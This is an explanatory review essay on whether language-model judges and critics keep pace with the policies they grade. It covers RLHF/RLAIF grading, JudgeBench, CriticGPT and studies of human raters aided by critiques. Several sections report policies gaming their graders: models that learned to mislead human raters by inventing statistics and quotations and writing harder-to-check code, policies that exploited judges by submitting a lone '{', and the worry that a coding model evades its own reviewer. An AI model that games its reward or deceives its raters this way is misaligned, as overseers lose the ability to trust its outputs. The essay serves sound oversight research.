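# Whether language-model judges and critics can keep pace with the models they grade

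## What does it mean for a judge to keep pace with a policy?

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text. Developers then shape its behaviour by having a grader score its answers to prompts and using a training algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that teaches by reward. Developers also grade finished models to compare them with rivals or to decide whether a new version is better. The grader used to be a person or a program built on people's preferences, but increasingly it is another language model. How useful its grades are depends on whether it stays accurate as the models it grades improve.

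### Who grades the answers

Some tasks can be graded without a judge. A maths problem may have a known numerical answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Developers then have the ground truth, the correct verdict on an answer, known independently of any grader. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI rewarded its model this way for mathematics and coding. Summaries, advice, creative writing and open-ended research have no such check, so a person or a model has to judge them.

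The older method is to show people two answers and ask which is better. Because this is slow and expensive, developers collect a set of these preferences and use them to train a reward model, whose scores serve as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge is a language model that gives a verdict or score on another model's answer, often guided only by written instructions. When a judge supplies the reward, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) observed in *JudgeBench*, a test set for judges, that the line between the two kinds of grader is blurring, because a judge's preferences can train a policy just as a reward model's scores can.

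*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how verdicts turn into rewards on questions that have no answer key. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. If three criteria weigh 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and the last, it earns 0.7. The policy writes several answers to the same question (eight in the paper's experiments), and training favours those that score above the rest of the group. A judge's mistake therefore does harm by changing how the answers compare. If the judge accepts one wrong answer and rejects the other seven, training pushes the policy towards the wrong one.

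A reference answer is a known correct answer that developers show to the judge, and a reference-free judge works without one. A frozen judge is one that developers leave unchanged while the policy trains against it. A critic is a language model that writes a critique, a text naming specific errors in an answer, for a person or a judge to read before deciding how good the answer is.

Laboratories already use models' verdicts in training. Moonshot used a judge for instructions that a program cannot check, plus an extra check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. It trained another judge to find factual claims that the supplied context does not support, and used it as a reward model. For open-ended requests, K2 compared its own answers in pairs against rubrics, and the resulting ranking supplied the reward. (Moonshot calls K2 a "critic" in this role, though by the definitions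 above it is a judge.) Moonshot kept updating this judge during training on tasks with checkable answers. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a system that writes research reports, a strong model first scored sample reports and explained its scores. The developers then trained a separate judge on those examples and made it the main source of reward, because it made large-scale training affordable.

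### Why grading gets harder

These judges are usually measured against people, who were already struggling to grade model outputs before the judges arrived. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. Tan and colleagues similarly say that crowdworkers under time pressure lack the expertise to check code and mathematical proofs, and may pick the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible.

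This should get worse as policies improve, for two reasons. First, a rater's ability stays the same while the answers move on to harder subjects and their mistakes become less obvious. Second, the reward tracks the rater's approval, so training favours approval over correctness wherever the two differ. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes the likely result, a policy whose answers look good to a careless evaluator but are flawed in ways that exploit human biases. Both arguments apply only to tasks without an easy, reliable check, which include much of what people would most like capable models to do.

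Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. The usual proposal is to let AI help with the grading. *Self-critiquing models* argues that confirming a bug someone else has pointed out is easier than finding it, so a person with a critic could grade work that the person could not grade alone. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) adds that critics will keep improving, while human intelligence will not.

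That second argument compares critics with people, but the comparison that matters for grading is between the grader and the policy. A critic that improves every year can still fall behind a policy that improves faster. The bug example also assumes, as *Self-critiquing models* openly states, that checking the help is simpler than checking the original answer. This is true of a misplaced bracket but may not be true of an objection to step forty of a long proof, and a reader who can't tell a sound objection from a plausible but wrong one gains little from it. How much critics actually help human raters has to be measured by experiment.

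The same issue is more acute when a model replaces the human judge, since developers may well choose a judge weaker than the policy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a common framing of scalable oversight in which a weaker but trusted human or model judge oversees a stronger model that is not yet trusted. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for developers to use the previous generation of a model to judge the next. A gap can also open within one training run, as in their experiment, where the policy started slightly worse than its judge at solving the maths problems but quickly overtook it.

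### What the accuracy figures measure

A judge that only accepts or rejects answers can err by rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one. Its true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The false positive rate usually matters more for training, because each false acceptance rewards a mistake.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, merges the two and can give a useless judge a high score. If 90% of the answers in a test set are correct, a judge that accepts everything scores 90%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the verdicts and the ground truth, corrects for this. It runs from −1 (every verdict wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (every verdict right). By convention, a judge that accepts everything gets 0.

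Some judges give a score instead of a verdict, so their false positive rate depends on where the developer sets the pass mark. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a pass mark. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the judge scores every correct answer above every wrong one.

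All of these describe how well a judge tells right from wrong, which is not quite the same as how useful it is for providing rewards. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that gave true-or-false verdicts with judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10. With the more capable of their two judges, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in every setting where the researchers measured accuracy. They attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties, which gives the policy more groups of answers to learn from. The gains were mostly small, and a third model did the final scoring. Still, a judge's accuracy is best read as a limit on how much a policy can safely learn from it, rather than a forecast of how good the policy will be.

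### Three senses of "keeping pace"

A developer who claims that a judge has kept pace with a series of improving policies could be referring to the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of test items, its accuracy on the answers the current policy writes, or its accuracy after a policy has trained against it. Published figures often concern the fixed set, which is the easiest of the three to measure but the least informative about training.

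A score on a fixed set holds only for answers like the ones in the set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge's instructions on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same judge and instructions matched them 51.9% of the time. Part of the drop must come from tuning on the same items that produced the 80%, but whatever the cause, that score did not carry over to the work the judge was meant to do.

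The share of accepted answers that are correct depends on the policy as well as the judge. If a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the policy is right 60% of the time, then out of 100 answers the judge accepts 48 of the 60 correct ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. About 86% of the accepted answers are correct. The developer then moves the policy to harder questions, where it is right only 20% of the time. With the same error rates, the judge now accepts 16 of the 20 correct answers and 16 of the 80 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is as likely to be wrong as right.

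The share of correct answers can also rise. If a policy gets better at the same questions, its accepted answers become more trustworthy even if the judge doesn't improve. But developers have a reason to replace questions a policy has mastered, because those questions teach it little. Moonshot, for example, filtered K2's training problems to keep those of moderate difficulty, measured by how often the model already solved them. Each new generation of policy is therefore likely to be trained on questions it often gets wrong, where a given false positive rate does the most harm.

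Training against the judge can also change the judge's error rates. Suppose the policy, still right 20% of the time, learns to write the kind of wrong answers this judge tends to accept, until the judge accepts 55% of its wrong answers. Of every 100 answers, the judge now accepts 44 wrong ones along with the 16 correct ones, so only about 27% of accepted answers are correct.

| Policy is right | Judge accepts, of wrong answers | Judge accepts, of all answers | Correct, of accepted answers | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
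|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 56% | 86% | 80% | 0.59 |
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 50% | 80% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 55% | 60% | 27% | 52% | 0.20 |

A developer without ground truth can see only the column for all accepted answers. That figure is higher in the last row than in the first, so a policy that is right a third as often appears to be doing slightly better. Accuracy stays at 80% between the first two rows, even though the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 86% to 50%. MCC does fall, but a fall in MCC doesn't identify the cause, since it drops a little when the mix of right and wrong answers shifts and a lot when the judge accepts more wrong answers. In experiments such as that of Kenton and colleagues, who treat a falling MCC as their sign that the policy is exploiting the judge, a small fall could come from the mix alone. The false positive rate and the AUC do not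 depend on the mix, provided the answers within each class stay the same, so they are better guides to whether the judge has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The jump from 20% to 55% is invented for the example, but similar rises do occur. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small models on grade-school maths, with their own verdicts as the reward and no reference answers. After training, frozen copies of the original judges accepted a much larger share of the models' wrong answers; for one model, the share rose from 65% to 89%. Zhou suppressed the models' reasoning to keep their accuracy low, which left many wrong answers to exploit, so the size of the effect is specific to that set-up.

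A judge that is more accurate before training can still be easier to exploit during it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained identical starting policies against two judges, both of which could see a reference answer. Before training, one judge had an accuracy of 0.979 and the other 0.933. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. The difference came from answers that ordinary accuracy tests rarely contain. The more accurate judge would accept a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct solution to 63% of the problems, compared with 13% for the other judge. Lyu and colleagues had planted such junk answers in the policies' earlier training because the original model almost never produced them (19 times in about 175,000 responses). The experiment therefore doesn't show how often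 a more accurate judge is easier to exploit when nobody plants such answers.

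## Do critique models help human raters find errors they would miss?

A critic can help only if raters miss errors that it could point out. How often they miss such errors depends on the task, the time they have, and how the graded model learned to write its answers.

### How often unaided raters accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having human raters judge model outputs from before and after a round of RLHF. One model answered questions with two answer choices about stories some 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. Another wrote Python programs to solve algorithm puzzles. Thirty-five freelancers judged the story answers, with three minutes for each and the story in front of them. Ten students of computing and electronics judged the programs, with ten minutes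 for each, and could run them on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers paid raters more for correct verdicts.

They trained the question-answering policy twice, once with a reward model built for that task and once with a general one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle, because raters in a pilot study had mostly tried two or three simple tests. The false positive rates below cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

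| Task and source of reward | False positive rate, before and after | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

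Training barely improved the policies at either task, but it changed how their mistakes looked. The question-answering policy invented statistics and quotations, and its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent. The programming policy wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on running tests. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its structure made the error easy to locate. The students put in no less effort after the policy was trained, spending slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

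ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises a serious objection to these findings, tracing much of the effect to the training code. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate left too little to settle 86–88% of the questions. The reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. A policy trained this way can't learn to be right and can only learn to sound more convincing. In the re-run, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time. When the researchers gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and let it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three settings, the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study. For the programs, they found that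 the training code had cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and capped answers at 384 tokens, which may account for some of the dense code.

I therefore think the study is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces a misleading policy, but better evidence about raters. Motivated raters who had the story or a working interpreter accepted 30% to 47% of the policy's wrong answers before it learned to persuade, and 48% to 70% afterward. A critic would have many missed errors to find.

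### The first large test of critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied a fairly easy task, summarising one aspect of a story or article. They paid people to write summaries, point out flaws in summaries and mark which criticisms were helpful. They then fine-tuned a single model on all these examples, so the same model wrote the summaries and criticised them.

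In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt one with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from the same people writing a second version with a deliberately hidden flaw.

Labellers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. On the model's own summaries, labellers working alone found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found something 78% of the time, and the average rating fell to 4.9.

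Critiques helped labellers list more criticisms without noticeably lowering the share that were valid, although a labeller who reads eight critiques may accept a few bad ones. In the summaries with a hidden flaw, labellers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The summaries' writers, who knew what the flaw was, also judged everything else the labellers had listed. They considered 73% of it valid when the labellers worked alone and 71% when they had critiques.

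Even so, labellers with the critic's help missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and most of the extra flaws they found elsewhere were minor. The task took people ten minutes at most, which left the critic little room to help. Saunders and colleagues also had no ground truth beyond the hidden flaws, so the drop in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9 could mean that they became fairer or merely harsher. Their labellers were looking for flaws, and later experiments tested whether a critic helps raters reach the right overall verdict more often.

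Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing ability, each criticising its own summaries. The better models' summaries were harder to fault. Labellers found no flaw in more than 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. But the stronger models also gave helpful criticisms of their own flawed summaries more often, so within this family, skill at criticism grew faster than the difficulty of finding flaws. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning.

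### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

A model can be good at telling flawed summaries from sound ones and still be unable to describe the flaws. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues have a model write two summaries of the same text. They then choose one by each of two methods and compare the quality of the choices. The first method uses the model's own flaw detector and chooses the summary it rates less likely to have a flaw. In the second, the model writes a critique of each summary, a person checks whether each critique is valid and how severe the problem is, and they choose the summary with the milder problem.

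Each pick is then compared with the first of the two summaries, and a tie counts as half a win. Random picks score 50%. Perfect picks score 75%, because half the time the first summary is the better one and the pick ties with itself, and the other half the pick wins outright (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1). If the flaw detector's picks scored 65% and the critiques' picks scored 58%, the seven-point gap would roughly measure what the model can detect but can't communicate to a person.

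The researchers called this the gap between discrimination and critique. Critiques got better as the models grew, but on summaries, the one realistic task, the detector beat them by a roughly constant margin from the weakest model to the strongest. Among four artificial tasks with known answers, the detector did better on a logic puzzle, and the critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap perhaps shrank with scale on most of these tasks, but it moved in the opposite direction on reading comprehension.

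Human raters can do little with flaws that a model detects but can't explain. If a model flags a forty-page legal summary but its written critique doesn't identify a real error, the rater can trust the flag, which makes the model the judge and the rater redundant. Or the rater can check the summary, find nothing wrong, and approve it. If that approval becomes a reward, the policy learns that this kind of flaw isn't penalized. An ideal critic would enable a person to see every flaw the model detects.

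There may also be good reasons why some flags never turn into critiques. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a detector could recognise a labeller's style and mark down the summary because that labeller tends to make mistakes. This is a decent statistical guess, but it isn't a criticism of anything in the summary itself. Critiques may beat the detector on some tasks because a person checks them, so a model can try out a complaint it has little confidence in and let the person decide.

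### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI tried again with a task that is hard for people, reviewing code that ChatGPT had written for real users. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues) describes CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Given a question and an answer, it quotes lines of the answer and comments on each. In one example, a program is supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", and it checks that the file's path starts with those characters. The critic points out that files in a directory whose name starts the same way would also pass.

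Human preferences are hard to use for training a critic, because raters who can't find a bug also can't tell whether a critique has found it. OpenAI's researchers got round this by paying contractors to insert a subtle bug into one of ChatGPT's answers and describe it as if reporting it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.

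The same contractor then compared several critiques of the tampered code, including their own description of the bug, and scored each one on whether it caught the bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it raised invented or trivial problems, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to score highly on the reward model. Critics trained without the tampered code did much worse when GPT-4 scored them. McAleese and colleagues think this is because contractors agreed with each other less when they had no known bug to refer to.

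The last step happens when the critic is in use, with no further training. The researchers had noticed that critics which list more problems catch more real bugs and also invent more fake ones. So they added a search. The program forces the critic to begin quoting a line of code and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic start another comment on each, and repeats. Four rounds produce 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 candidate critiques. The program then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

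reward-model score + (length bonus × number of comments).

Raising the bonus makes critiques longer, and they report more real bugs but also more false ones. Developers can therefore choose the balance without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance is best for a rater who has to act on the critiques.

### What CriticGPT caught, and what people added

The contractors were reasonably strong competition for the models. They came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and look things up. Raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. Even ordinary ChatGPT, simply asked for a critique, caught many more of the inserted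 bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attribute the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance), and then to some bugs being very hard to spot. They add that some people could surely beat the models.

The lower figure is more relevant to raters because CriticGPT trained on inserted bugs. But the natural errors are also a biased sample. OpenAI collected them from answers in which an earlier rater had spotted a clear problem, so they exclude errors that people consistently miss.

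McAleese and colleagues looked for missed errors by running CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. Where the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they marked them down that far only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the critic's help a little, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had singled out, and some contractors may have agreed with a critique that was wrong. Still, the difference is fourfold, on data that OpenAI had been using for training.

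The researchers also trained critics of several sizes and compared them with ordinary ChatGPT-style models of the same sizes. In both groups, the larger models missed fewer inserted bugs. By extending the trend for the ordinary models, the researchers estimated that matching the trained critic would take about 30 times more pre-training compute (the computing spent on learning to predict text), though they call this extrapolation naive. The result suggests that critic training can improve bug-finding a lot with far less compute than scaling up pre-training would take. It doesn't show that critics keep up with the models they grade, since every critic faced the same kinds of bug, whereas a model with 30 times the compute would presumably make subtler mistakes than the GPT-4 of 2024.

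To test human-AI teams, contractors were given a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted some comments and kept others unchanged, and less often added new ones. The resulting reviews covered many more of the serious problems than contractors found alone, and about as many as CriticGPT found alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than the contractors' unaided ones. At the same level of coverage, the teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did alone at any setting of the length bonus. The contractors contributed mostly by filtering CriticGPT's comments, which is useful as long as they can tell which comments are false. They may not be able to do this for harder code.

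McAleese and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The code samples were short, and none involved several files. The inserted bugs differ from the ones models make naturally. Real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to explain in one comment, and they did not investigate these. The critics' rate of invented bugs remained "quite high". They also did not train a policy on the improved labels to see whether it wrote better code.

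### Whether raters trust the help too much

Both OpenAI studies measured how many problems people found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured whether people reached the right verdict, which is what a reward depends on. At Google DeepMind, they asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was accurate. The correct labels came from careful human raters. They also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict.

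The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, individual crowdworkers 75.1%, and the majority vote of several crowdworkers 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. It makes sense to keep people involved in checking these sentences, so Jain and colleagues used them to test different kinds of help, each with a separate group of crowdworkers.

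Most kinds of help had no measurable effect on overall accuracy, but showing only the search results and the selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When crowdworkers saw the full reasoning and the verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to about 85% on sentences the fact-checker got right. On sentences it got wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, even though the interface warned them repeatedly that the reasoning and verdict might be misleading. The two effects roughly cancelled out. With only the search results and quotations, accuracy rose to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and did not fall where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% with no help).

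A critique falls between these two kinds of help. It argues for a conclusion, like the fact-checker's reasoning, but a good one also points to something the rater can check, like a quotation. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted line of code, which seems sensible for this reason. This comparison is an inference from Jain and colleagues' results, since they did not test critiques that only attack an answer.

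The study's later results matter more for keeping pace. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of crowdworkers, once the workers had more practice, unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and showing the full reasoning with the verdict and a confidence score made people significantly worse. So help that works for a novice can hurt a practised rater, and a developer would have to keep re-testing it. People also had little room to contribute. The best result in the study, 91.3% accuracy overall, came from giving the 280 hard sentences to crowdworkers who saw quotations and leaving the rest to the fact-checker. But those sentences are only 15% of the set, and a better fact-checker would probably leave fewer of them.

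Experts also miss errors in a judge's output. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a judge made of three language-model agents that rates teaching videos, and tests whether experts catch errors planted in its output. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Their level of agreement, used as a score, separated planted errors from correct outputs fairly well (an AUC of 0.77), but they rarely acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the judge's output contained a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was correct. When raters have doubts but leave their ratings unchanged, those doubts don't affect the policy's reward.

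Critiques can also make raters agree without making them right. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference submission after reading the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One submission proves very little, but the four raters may have anchored on the critique. That would be worrying for RLHF, because developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good data, and a shared critic could raise agreement by leading raters to miss the same errors.

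If raters can't tell good critiques from bad ones, one response is to criticise the critiques. Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts with AI critiques for human raters and moves on to critiques of those critiques, which leads naturally to debate between two models. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) offers some evidence that people do better at these higher levels of critique. People who answered the questions themselves did worse than the model, Qwen2.5-7B. On Chinese college-entrance maths, the model got 46.1% right, people who criticised its answers reached 53.1%, and people who criticised critiques reached 56.3%. These gains are a few points from a low base, and the 7-billion-parameter model is far weaker than the systems people worry about overseeing.

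### Critics in everyday code review

OpenAI has since deployed a successor to CriticGPT, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. It comments on pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for approval before merging them into a shared codebase. They consider CriticGPT unsuitable for this job. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the code, and in human evaluations it caught more serious problems with fewer false alarms than a model that was given only the changed lines.

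By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. It also reviews every pull request inside OpenAI, Trębacz said in a talk of the same name.

The reviewer's design takes the cost of people's attention seriously. A comment is worth making, according to Trębacz and colleagues, if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Say a real bug would cost an hour to fix later, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes a further ten. Then the comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If checking takes half an hour, the threshold rises to about 57%. On this rule, the first comments to go are the ones that are hard to check, and those include the subtle problems that human reviewers are most likely to miss by themselves. OpenAI accepts this knowingly. It gave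 up some real bugs for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that programmers will ignore a noisy reviewer.

When the reviewer leaves a comment, the programmer changes the code in 52.7% of cases. This is decent evidence that the comments are useful, though OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and a programmer may accept a suggestion that fixes nothing. The figure also doesn't count the bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues say they saw fewer merged changes that later needed a fix, but they give no numbers. They call over-reliance a serious risk because a team may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

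On pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, programmers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments, compared with 53% on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues interpret this as the reviewer being similarly effective on both. But when they gave the reviewer less computation in a separate test, its detection of known problems fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so the researchers expect both to improve together, and they watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. They say there is no clean way to measure this. The test set contains only problems that an earlier reviewer raised and a person confirmed, so it would not include any error that the writer makes and both generations of reviewer overlook.

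### Nobody has tested the resulting policy

The point of helping raters is to train a better policy. The obvious test would train two copies of the same policy, one on labels from unaided raters and the other on labels from raters with a critic, then compare them against ground truth. McAleese and colleagues describe this as the ideal evaluation and say it was too expensive. No one appears to have published such a test since.

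They assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, but noted that it might not, because a critic can introduce new, consistent biases. Consistent errors can do more harm than random ones. Suppose unaided raters miss half of all bugs at random and always approve sound code. They then approve buggy programs half as often as sound ones, so training still pushes the policy towards sound code. Now suppose a critic helps raters catch 90% of bugs, but they always miss the other 10%, which are all of one kind, such as a problem that appears only when two parts of a program run at the same time. Although raters catch far more bugs overall, training puts no pressure on the policy to avoid this kind. If programs with this bug are easier to write than correct ones, the policy will tend to produce more of them.

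The closest published experiments leave out either the critique model or the human rater. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on critiques that people wrote, then optimises a policy against it, and reports that both improved, but those people had no help from a critique model. *CTRL*, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards a critic when its advice leads another model to write code that passes tests, so no human rater has to read the critique. Trębacz and colleagues say that training for OpenAI's coding models also relies on automated checks, where false alarms matter less because no person has to deal with them. Developers who can run tests or use a model judge may no longer think it worth paying people to read critiques. That leaves untested whether critique models help human raters on the tasks where those raters matter most, such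 as advice or open-ended research.

Wen and colleagues similarly complain that hardly any of the proposed aids for human raters have been tested on actively misleading errors. They credit Saunders and colleagues as an exception, and CriticGPT's contractors also chose bugs that an earlier critic tended to miss. But in both cases, people planted the errors. A policy trained on the approval of critic-assisted raters would get thousands of attempts to find errors that both the critic and the rater miss, and neither study shows how well critics and raters would do against such a policy.

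## How accurate are model judges on hard questions?

Developers who replace human raters with a model judge need to know how often it is right on work that people struggle to check. In 2024, Tan and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, did little better than guessing when picking the correct answer from a pair. How they chose the pairs and scored the verdicts explains much of that result, and newer judges have done far better on the same pairs.

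### How JudgeBench pairs up answers

Tan and colleagues took questions with known answers from three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro supplied college-level multiple-choice knowledge questions with up to ten options, LiveBench supplied logic puzzles and competition maths, and LiveCodeBench supplied programming contest problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers graded its answers with the answer key or the tests. They threw out every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each remaining question.

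The final set has 350 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because one model wrote both answers, they are similar in style, and a judge can't choose by style or favour its own writing over another model's. The wrong answers also tend to be plausible, since they come from a model that can sometimes solve the problem. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini re-check the grades and dropped answers on which it disagreed with the automatic checker, most of which were correct but in an unexpected format.

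The tests covered several kinds of judge. Prompted judges are ordinary models given instructions, and the more elaborate instructions make the model write its own answer before it compares the two it is judging. Fine-tuned judges have extra training on human preferences or on GPT-4's verdicts. ChatEval has two copies of GPT-4o discuss the pair of answers before scoring it. The table gives a selection of the scores, in percent, including one for an early-2025 reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies.

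| Judge | Type | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | prompted | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, own answer first | prompted | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own answer first | prompted | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| JudgeLM-7B | fine-tuned | 23.4 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 11.9 | 25.1 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | fine-tuned | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
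| ChatEval | several agents | 32.5 | 31.6 | 44.6 | 31.0 | 34.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning model | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

Small differences between scores in the table may be due to chance. A score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points on 350 pairs and about 7.6 on the 42 coding pairs. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge set to 770 pairs, six judges' scores changed by up to four points, though their ranking stayed the same.

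### What counts as chance

Tan and colleagues compare these scores with 50% and describe most of the fine-tuned judges as worse than random. The scoring rule explains how a judge can score 25% on a choice between two answers. If the judge were really wrong that often, reversing its verdicts would make it useful.

Judges tend to favour an answer for its position, so Tan and colleagues show each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. The judge gets the point only if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. A judge that guesses at random and keeps the same answer after the swap therefore scores 50% on average, while one that guesses afresh each time scores 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer is right exactly once per pair and scores 0%.

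Some real judges perform about as well as guessing or always picking the first answer. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested a model that picks an answer by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Swapping the order of the answers almost never changed its choice, but it scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, about what a consistent guesser would. JudgeLM-7B changed its verdict on 60% of pairs when the order was swapped and scored about what coin flips would. Mistral-7B, a small model with no training as a judge, picked the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons and scored 7.4%.

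For a judge that always names a winner, the rule reduces to a short formula. If *a* is the share of its verdicts that are right, averaged over both orders, and *f* is the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes its verdict, then

JudgeBench score = *a* − *f*/2,

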